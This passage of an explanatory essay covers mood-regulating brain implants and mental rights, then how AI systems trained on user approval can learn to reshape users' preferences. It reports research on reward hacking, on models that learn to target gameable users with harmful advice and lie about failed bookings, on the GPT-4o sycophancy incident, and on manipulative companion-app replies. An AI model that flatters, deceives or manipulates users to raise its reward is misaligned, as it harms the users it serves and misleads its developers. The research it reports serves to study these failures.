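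Some results are more encouraging. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* cites a trial by Bergfeld and colleagues in which 10 of 25 patients improved significantly. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers predict therapeutic* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2025) reports a newer trial in Shanghai in which half of 26 patients responded and 35% reached remission, though these rates come from an open-label phase. The University of Cambridge promised blinded results shortly in its press release, *Deep brain stimulation successful for one in two patients with treatment-resistant severe*, and the research team has separately reported that stimulation worked better than sham stimulation.

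The Shanghai surgeons stimulated two regions, the nucleus accumbens and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. An earlier blinded study of the bed nucleus alone, *No Consistent Antidepressant Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation of the Bed Nucleus*, had only eight patients, and none met the criteria for response while blinded. Either stimulating the nucleus accumbens as well makes a difference, or one of the two studies is misleading.

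Unlike these trials, the continuing UCSF trial tests a closed loop, and its design could settle whether a timer would work as well. Lampert and colleagues explain that after mapping and implantation, each patient goes through blinded periods of closed-loop stimulation, intermittent stimulation on a fixed schedule, and sham stimulation, in random order. If the closed loop beats sham but not the fixed schedule, the stimulation works and the sensing adds little. The registry entry, *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression*, lists the trial as recruiting. In a sister trial, UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression*, each of the three conditions lasts twelve weeks.

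Zhejiang University announced in November 2026 that all six patients with its DeepAxtiv system had responded within one to eight weeks and five had reached remission. Faisal (2026), in *China's DeepAxtiv Brain Implant Reports 100% Response in Early Depression Trial*, defines a response as a fall of more than half in a patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale. According to Inside BCI, the system picks a site for each patient, turns brain activity into a measure of symptoms and also adjusts the stimulation settings, which the UCSF device could not do. In one patient, symptoms changed markedly when the stimulation was turned off and eased when it was turned back on. This is the best evidence from the six cases, but there is no sign that the patient was blinded, and the team leader founded the company commercialising the system. Without a control group, the six cases cannot show how much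 of the improvement came from the stimulation, let alone from the closed loop. The company plans registration trials for 2027.

### Who acts when the device stimulates

Suppose the UCSF device delivers a burst and the woman, feeling better, decides to phone a friend. She has clearly acted, but it is less clear whether the implant has too. Tesink and colleagues start from the standard philosophical account, on which an event is an action if a person's mental states, such as her intentions, cause it in the right way. If a man intends to pull a trigger, and the thought frightens him so much that his finger twitches and fires the gun, his intention caused the shot but in the wrong way.

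Tesink and colleagues imagine a device that stimulates a person's neurons so that she forms the intention to wave, and her arm then moves as it normally would. One might object that the intention is not really hers, and so neither is the wave. The objection is much weaker for a mood implant, because the user still thinks of a friend, decides whether to phone and finds something to say herself.

The patient's agency has probably grown, since severe depression makes it hard to act on any intention. But her sense of being in control is weak evidence of this, because she cannot feel the bursts and so cannot tell what the implant contributed from what she would have felt anyway. Patient X could have felt entirely in charge while her self-control was failing, and the same is possible for any user who cannot feel the device working.

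Sara Goering and colleagues (2021) think that agency is relational. People often depend on others to take up their intentions and help carry them out, and a patient might come to see her implant as "a supportive helper", a phrase Tesink and colleagues quote. This view suits the treatment of depression well, because the patient wants to get better and cannot do so by trying harder. But a helper normally responds to what someone intends, whereas this implant responds to gamma activity in her brain. The clinicians took up her intentions when she told them what she wanted and rated how she felt. If they stopped asking, the device would keep delivering the same bursts, but it would be harder to call it her helper.

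Philipp Kellmeyer and colleagues (2016) argue that a device has intelligence and autonomy, and seems to qualify as a moral agent, when its machine learning is so complex that even its engineers cannot predict what it will do. The UCSF implant is far more predictable, since anyone who knows its threshold can work out when it will deliver a burst. It is also doubtful that unpredictability makes a device a moral agent, though it gives the engineers a good reason to restrict the device.

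Tesink and colleagues assume a weaker standard, adapted from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. A system is a minimal moral agent if it operates without direct control, interacts with its surroundings, adapts, and does things that have moral consequences. It need not be conscious or deserve blame. A detector with a fixed threshold arguably does not adapt, so the argument applies mainly to implants that learn.

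### Rights over the mind

Whether an implant is an agent matters because several philosophers believe people have moral rights over their own minds, whether or not any law recognises those rights. The proposed rights include mental integrity, mental self-determination and freedom of thought, and they differ in scope. Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel want to protect people from severe interference by the state and third parties. Tesink and colleagues quote another version that covers intentional interference "through non-rational means", which would include even a mild electrical pulse if the patient had not agreed to it. Valid consent normally prevents an infringement under either version.

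Infringing a right also requires someone other than the person who holds it. Lightning that triggers a seizure violates nobody's rights, and neither does a person who upsets herself by recalling a trauma. Tesink and colleagues therefore ask whether the implant is someone other than the user, and set out three possible answers.

If the implant is a separate agent, it can wrong Patient X as another person could, and it may have done so even though no human chose that stimulation. A doctor who knew about the stimulation and left the device running could then be complicit.

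The implant might instead be a partner that sometimes acts jointly with the user and sometimes separately, and her rights would then apply only when the two act separately. But joint action usually requires each side to be aware of the other's intentions, and a user cannot know what an opaque algorithm is about to do. Tesink and colleagues admit that joint and separate action would be hard to tell apart, so a patient could hardly rely on these rights.

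Finally, the implant might be part of the user, supplying her mind with input much as her visual cortex does. Walter Glannon argues that sharing control with a device is not fundamentally different from sharing it with the unconscious processes of one's own brain. On this view, Patient X's euphoria infringes her rights no more than an uninvited memory does. Her doctor might still be negligent but could not be complicit, because there is no other wrongdoer.

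This last view has a problem when someone else controls the target. Suppose a woman has had an implant for ten years and thinks of it as part of herself. Her employer, who pays for it, persuades the manufacturer to lower the threshold so that she stays calm while the company cuts her pay. The electrodes haven't moved, and the bursts affect her mood by the same route. If that close involvement in her mental life made the implant part of her before the change, it still is, and the implant itself infringes nothing, even though somebody has plainly wronged her.

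Tesink and colleagues can accept this verdict, because they say that her rights stop being relevant only if no other person is infringing them. The employer and the manufacturer are infringing them, just as someone who spikes a drink wrongs the victim even though the drug acts on the victim's own nerve cells. They wrong her because they changed the target without her agreement, whether or not the implant is part of her.

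A defender could reply that the implant stopped being part of her once somebody else took over its target. That may be the more natural view, but it makes whether an implant is part of its user depend on who controls its target. Few present devices would pass a strict version of that test, since researchers or clinicians control the settings. A more lenient version would let others control them on her behalf, within limits she has agreed to, as long as she can withdraw her agreement.

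Lampert and colleagues want clinicians to be able to program future psychiatric implants remotely, which would spare patients many journeys but could also make it easier to change a target. Withdrawing can be difficult. Lampert and colleagues estimate that removing and replacing a device costs about $75,500, and note that US insurers generally have no legal duty to pay for removal without a physical medical reason. A patient who objects only to the new target might have to pay for the operation herself.

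## How an AI system comes to change what its users feel and want

The San Francisco mood implant ran on fixed settings, so it could not find new ways of acting on its patient, as an AI system can during training. Developers choose a reward, and an algorithm makes whatever behaviour led to a high reward more likely. If the reward depends on a user's later approval, mood or engagement, a system can increase its reward by serving the user better or by making the user easier to please. The algorithm reinforces both, so a system may end up reshaping its users even though nobody intended it.

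### Preferences as part of what the system changes

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this problem mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that learns from rewards. At each step, the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed function *R* gives the step a reward. The system is trained to find the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. Using a fixed *R* amounts to assuming that the user's standards never change.

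Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. They add a variable θ for the user's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can now change the user as well as the world, with probabilities given by

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, so the same conversation can be worth a lot to a user in June and very little by the standards she had in January. Before anyone can add up the rewards, they have to decide which standards to use. With $x_t$ standing for step *t* (the state, the action and the state that follows), two natural choices are

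$$U_{\text{current}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(x_t) \qquad\qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(x_t)$$

The first sum uses the user's preferences at each step to evaluate that step, while the second uses her preferences at the start to evaluate every step. *H* is the horizon, the number of steps that training takes into account.

In the paper's main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and the system earns 100 points for each one after that. Over three or more steps, the system gets the highest total by continuing to show Bob conspiracy theories if each step is scored by his preferences at the time. If every step is scored by his initial preferences, the best policy is to leave him alone.

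Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a user can change once and cannot change back. Suppose the changed user would give higher average rewards in the long run than the system could ever earn from the unchanged user. Then, over a long enough horizon, changing the user is the best policy by current preferences.

### A worked example

A woman wants honest criticism of her novel and uses an assistant for ten sessions, rating each from 0 to 1. Under policy A, the assistant criticises the draft. She finds this useful but not always pleasant, and rates every session 0.6. Under policy B, it praises the draft and tells her she is gifted. She finds this unhelpful at first and rates the first two sessions 0.3. By the third session she has come to want praise more than criticism, and she rates the remaining eight 0.9. With her original preferences, she would have rated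 those eight only 0.4 each.

| Policy and standard | Sessions 1–2 | Sessions 3–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, by current or initial preferences | 2 × 0.6 | 8 × 0.6 | 6.0 |
| B, by current preferences | 2 × 0.3 | 8 × 0.9 | 7.8 |
| B, by initial preferences | 2 × 0.3 | 8 × 0.4 | 3.8 |

Policy A totals 6.0 under both her current and initial preferences because it doesn't change them. Policy B totals 7.8 under her current preferences and 3.8 under her initial ones, so training on current preferences would select B, while training on initial preferences would select A.

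Which policy does better also depends on how many sessions are counted. B scores 0.3 lower than A in each of the first two sessions and 0.3 higher in each later one, so their totals are equal after four sessions and B's is higher from the fifth. A system trained only on the next session's rating would choose A.

A developer could also judge all ten sessions by the preferences the user has at the end. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on human ratings resembles this, because raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded them. The woman disliked the first two sessions at the time, but if she now rates them 0.9 as well, they count in B's favour and it scores 9.0.

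The woman's satisfaction is real, so the company would have difficulty noticing that anything was wrong. If she had not changed, she would have rated those sessions 0.4. That rating counts against B, but no user ever enters it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalisation but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives end up in the user's preferences and serving them then looks like serving the user.

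### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what language models learn from this kind of reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with prior safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and other language models supplied the users' ratings. The researchers then trained the model on the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings.

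The experiments used four settings. Some users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. Others asked for a booking, which failed with an error they couldn't see. A third group was unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, and a fourth asked about politics. The original model behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use and theft, reporting failed bookings as successful, leaving out the risks of harmful actions and agreeing with extreme political views.

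The researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population to check whether they had built in the result by simulating users who rewarded bad answers. Most of the new users gave sensible feedback, and only a few were "gameable", meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It distinguished them using background notes on each user's character, for example that someone depended heavily on the chatbot. The result held when the notes did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

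Standard tests would probably have missed this. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing safety data into the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when safety data made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips instead.

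These experiments involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback in the third setting was unrealistic. The experiments also differed slightly from the worked example, because the gameable therapy users already wanted encouragement and the model learned to find them and supply it. The third setting comes closer to a preference shift, because those users began undecided and the model made them more likely to go ahead. But conversations lasted only one or two turns, and when the researchers tried horizons of up to ten, training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. The study is therefore good evidence that rewarding approval can produce selective, harmful behaviour, but weaker evidence that a model will work to change someone over several sessions for a later reward.

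Later work suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 open models in three adapted versions of these settings, with half of the users gameable. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy version (rank correlation with size −0.84) but more in the advice and political versions (0.81 and 0.72). The models had at most 14 billion parameters and were a few generations old, so it is hard to say what a frontier model would do.

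*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) finds that training a model for user satisfaction can make it readier to endorse every user, even those at fault, without targeting anyone. This happened when researchers trained a model on a mixed population. The model could still tell who was at fault, but it required less before taking a user's side. It did target users when it could see their traits. An assistant with a long memory of each user has far more of that information than one that starts every conversation afresh.

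### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

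Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it went ahead because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The ratings from the woman with the novel would have misled OpenAI in the same way, since they are higher under policy B.

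This is probably the best-documented failure of its kind in a widely used product, but the explanation comes from the company's own early assessment, which doesn't separate the effects of the several changes. The incident also shows only that the model flattered people, which doesn't establish that it changed what they wanted.

OpenAI's first remedy might not have solved the problem either. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if users eventually tire of flattery, but if they come to want it, as in the worked example, weighting long-term satisfaction would make policy B look better.

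Other developers have found user signals risky. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in production, describes models that predict whether a user will continue chatting or give a thumbs-up. The team noticed that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and goodbyes are common, so a system trained on the signal could learn to flatter. The team uses these predictions only as additional scores when ranking candidate answers, not as a direct reward.

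Rewarding an AI system for engagement has its own hazards. In the chat logs that *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. That is only a correlation, but training for longer conversations would reward such messages whether or not they were good for the user. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) acknowledges that developers could use simulated rewards like its own to optimise for addictive behaviour, but says it aims for long-term satisfaction.

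### What more recent models do

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, all of which now have successors. They counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses something it should have corrected or questioned. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the user's message raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in the older GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

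The users in this study were invented, and the researchers wrote each message to elicit agreement with that particular user, so the figures do not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. They show that models respond very differently to the same information. Inappropriate agreement was also more common with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement (34% without any profile) than with users open to it (14%). *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) finds that emotional content in a user's message also increases sycophancy. If both results hold in ordinary use, a user who is upset and unwilling to hear criticism may get the least correction.

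It is less clear that human approval makes models sycophantic. *Position* (2026) calls sycophancy predictable when preference labels reward affirmation, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the labels do so only weakly. In the two datasets with the larger effects, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than the reverse, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points, and in a third dataset by 1.5 points. Agreement was often preferred most where it was warranted.

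The exceptions may matter for products that learn from thumbs-up ratings. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Annotators for the third dataset, which was designed to capture diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The Chatbot Arena voters were ordinary users judging replies in their own conversations, which is closer to how people give thumbs-up ratings. But the two groups saw different examples, so the contrast is only suggestive.

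Developers who replace human raters with an AI judge can reintroduce sycophancy through the instructions they give it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". Training a small model on criteria that emphasised one of 20 such values produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than training on criteria that favoured the opposite. The researchers had chosen those 20 values because the values seemed likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

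Two other studies looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage. After training on example answers but before training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy scores they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

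*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shifting an answer towards a claim in the question from giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Models trained only to predict text already shifted towards the claim, and shifted further if it came from a professor. They largely kept a correct answer when the user merely objected, but every model with later training gave way more often. Yang and colleagues found that text-prediction models gave way a great deal, but the simulated users in that study escalated to arguments and citations, which may explain the difference.

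These results are evidence against the idea that approval training creates sycophancy from nothing. They are less relevant to the GPT-4o episode, because Yang and colleagues examined preference training on fixed sets of compared answers, not on continuing feedback from a model's own users. All of this research also measures how a model replies, usually in a single exchange. Finding out whether people's feelings and wants then change requires studies of people.

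### Technical remedies

Judging every session by the user's initial preferences makes Policy A the clear winner in the worked example, but it can also reward a system for preventing users from changing their minds. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system. By his initial preferences, the best policy is to keep him one, and to win him back if he starts to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking for his preferences again every month might not help, because if the system has kept Bob a believer, he will say he wants to remain one.

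Judging a system by the user's initial preferences can even encourage it to change the user. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will urge him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but by this standard the assistant should still keep him writing, because every year of poetry satisfies his initial preferences.

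**Penalising shifts from a baseline.** Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a compromise for systems that choose what people see in a feed. They train a model on past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then reward the recommender for the sum

$$\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{natural}})$$

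The three terms measure the chosen item's value under the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed "naturally". The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two terms count. The researchers' stand-in for natural development is a recommender that picks items at random.

In the researchers' simulation, an ordinary recommender with a long horizon scored 7.49 by users' current preferences and −0.08 by their initial ones. The penalised version scored 5.28 and 6.21, so it gave up some engagement but stayed much closer to what users had originally wanted. The experiment's design partly explains this result, because the penalised system was trained on the same measures the researchers used to judge it. They had also designed the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from shifting preferences.

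The result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose the woman's preferences would not have changed without the assistant, and let *w* be the combined weight on her unchanged preferences. Policy A then scores 6.0 + 6.0*w* and policy B scores 7.8 + 3.8*w*, so A scores higher only if *w* is above about 0.82. With a lower weight, the system still changes her preferences despite the penalty.

An assistant also lacks a good baseline. A random feed is a tolerable substitute for having no recommender, but a random assistant would be useless. Without an assistant, the woman might have shown her draft to a blunt friend or to nobody. Even if a developer could predict how she would have changed without the assistant, that change might not be good for her.

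**Path-specific objectives.** In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the incentive to change the user instead of penalising the change. They call part of the world "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm, and they treat users' preferences as an example. The system gets credit for the effects of its actions, except those that occur through the delicate part. The developer estimates what the user's preferences would have been under some default action and scores the outcome by those preferences. The last eight sessions of policy B would then count for 0.4 each instead of 0.9, and B would gain nothing by changing the user's preferences.

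A path-specific objective differs from always using the user's initial preferences when something other than the system changes the user. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round, but if the person falls in by accident, it uses the short path. Similarly, an assistant could adapt to a woman who wants different things after a divorce without having any incentive to cause the divorce.

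The method removes an incentive but does not prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulation where users grow fonder of whatever topics they see. Preferences still drifted, though more slowly than without the method, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The approach is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. A person's mood during long, intimate conversations may well not be stable in this sense. The developer must also know how the user would have changed otherwise, and experiments alone cannot establish this over more than one step.

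**Short horizons.** A system trained only on the next session would not adopt policy B, because B starts badly. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and removes the incentive for influence that lowers reward before raising it. But it also hides later harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks today but leaves users distrustful next week. A longer horizon would expose that harm, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

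Flattery that pleases at once is more like clickbait than like policy B, so shortening the horizon would not stop it. In the 2022 simulation, the unpenalised short-horizon recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less than the long-horizon one. A company might lengthen the horizon without noticing. If it trains each version on single replies but keeps the version that brings the most users back after a month, it is selecting for effects that take a month to appear.

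Short horizons also make a system worse at tasks whose benefits come later, such as teaching. *MONA* (2025) addresses this by having an overseer add reward for actions that seem useful for the future. The system can then learn to give criticism that hurts now, but it gains nothing from a long scheme that the overseer does not understand. It can still learn bad behaviour that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattery. To prevent this, the overseer would have to recognise flattery in an individual reply, which the GPT-4o testers only partly managed to do.

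**Requiring every version of the user to benefit.** The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight objectives and finds a weakness in each. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the user the system could produce would like it at least as much as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition.

With the novel, the same rule may be too permissive. If doing nothing is worth 0, policy B passes under the woman's initial preferences because they value it at 3.8. Policy A probably passes too. Her initial preferences favour A and her later ones presumably favour B, but the rule gives no way to choose between them.

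### When the change is growth

A more basic objection is that people often want to change, and many of them are right to. Suppose a man asks an assistant how to fill his evenings and it persuades him to learn the piano. He finds the first two sessions dull and rates them 0.3. By the third he has begun to love music, and he rates the other eight 0.9. His earlier self, who had no interest in music, would have rated those eight 0.4. These ratings are identical to the flattered novelist's, so an objective that uses only the ratings cannot stop the assistant from flattering her without also stopping it from persuading him to learn the piano.

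Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling Bob's story so that the influence seems desirable. They conclude that the right objective may sometimes be impossible to identify from the formal structure alone. This is a serious limitation for therapy and education, where the system's purpose is often to change the user.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in preference and may ignore illegitimate ones. For instance, a later view might deserve more weight if the person reached it by thinking through the relevant information. This approach fits the two cases better, but it requires knowing how each change came about, which the sums above don't take into account.

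Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to also evaluate the change from one set of preferences to another. The model could then account for the pianist welcoming how his tastes changed and the novelist objecting to how hers did. The developer would still have to decide whether to ask each of them before or after the change, which is a philosophical question that cannot be settled mathematically.

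## What studies of chatbot users have found

Researchers have run experiments on chatbot influence with more than 10,000 real people, whereas the flattered novelist is invented and the models that learned to exploit approval did so with simulated users. The experiments measure different things, so it helps to distinguish three possible outcomes. A conversation may lift someone's mood for an hour, change their preferences lastingly, or make them dependent, so that they feel they need the chatbot and are upset without it. Each can happen without the others. Most of the experiments end within minutes of a single conversation, so they provide little evidence about lasting change.

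### Replies that keep people talking

Some companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. On each app, they ran 200 short chats in which GPT-4o played a user who then said goodbye. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies to these goodbyes contained what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no such replies.

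The audit can't show why the other apps behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues point out that companies earn more when people stay longer. But on three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may be possessive because their creators wanted them to be.

To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Each participant then sent a goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could either leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read an exchange that ended with one of these replies, and rated how much it would make them consider giving up the app.

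| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

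Every manipulative reply kept people talking longer than an ordinary farewell did, but not because they were enjoying themselves. When the researchers tested the hint again with 1,160 people, it raised curiosity by at least 15 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. It worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite about it, including one person who offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST" after the chatbot had "grabbed" their arm.

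This is strong evidence that a single sentence can delay someone who has decided to leave. But the delay was short, and nobody checked whether participants' preferences had changed by the next day, so the experiment does not show a preference shift or dependence. The last column suggests that companies have a commercial reason to avoid guilt and threats, which put people off the app. They have less reason to avoid the hint, which kept people longest and did not make them more inclined to quit, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell.

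### Advice with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people either financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap product with continuing subscription fees or a way of coping that amounted to blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and then rated them again. Some talked to a neutral assistant, and others to one that the researchers had instructed to steer them covertly towards a particular harmful option.

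In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the figures were 61% and 28% according to the results section, though the abstract gives 36% for the neutral assistant. A third assistant, which also had a list of established psychological tactics, was no more effective than the manipulative one, so the hidden aim was apparently enough without them. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o.

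Participants' opinions of the assistants gave little sign of the manipulation. In the emotional scenarios, 86% of those with the manipulative assistant found it helpful, compared with 87% of those with the neutral one. The gap was somewhat wider in the financial scenarios (87% compared with 97.5%), where 13% of those with the manipulative assistant also mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

These effects are large, but the decisions were hypothetical and the products were invented and unbranded. A participant who switched from one imaginary fitness tracker to another probably trusted the assistant's advice rather than developing a new preference. So the experiment is better evidence that people defer to a dishonest assistant than that such an assistant changes what they want.

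Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, measured beliefs instead of choices. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask a chatbot for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness or investing. Some chatbots were neutral, while others had a hidden aim, either harmful or benevolent. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

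The ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting movement in either direction, but the median change was close to zero. The average also includes people who talked to a neutral chatbot, so it does not measure the effect of manipulation. A harmful hidden aim roughly doubled the odds of a participant moving towards the belief it served, which is more telling than the average. But the new belief was not necessarily worse. In the loneliness scenario, for instance, the statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, which may well be true.

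Shen and colleagues also applied several existing manipulation detectors to the conversations. Almost none of the scores were related to how much people's beliefs had changed, so the presence of recognisable tactics may not predict whether a conversation changes someone's mind.

### Agreement and its appeal

A chatbot can affect someone's judgement without having a hidden aim. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared advice from 11 models, including GPT-4o, with advice from people. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

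The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict of their own and discuss it in an eight-turn chat. Some talked to a sycophantic model that affirmed what they had done, and others to a model that did not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1.0 point more in the right and 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

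Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic model. After the live chats, they rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. They often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Sabour's participants rated good and bad advisers almost equally, but these participants rated the worse model higher, so a developer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the sycophantic one.

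Knowing that advice comes from an AI does not seem to reduce its influence. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. People thought less of the reply if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much. The influence may depend more on a reply's content than its source, because sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

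The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproving advice making people more willing to apologise, not only from flattery making them less willing. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, so it is hard to know who was right, and a few participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The paper's title refers to dependence, but the researchers measured trust and the intention to return after one conversation, and someone can want to return to an adviser without depending on it.

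### Four weeks of conversation

Two trials lasted long enough to look for dependence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal activity of an open model to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the least relationship-seeking version was cold and formal. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional matters, and others British politics.

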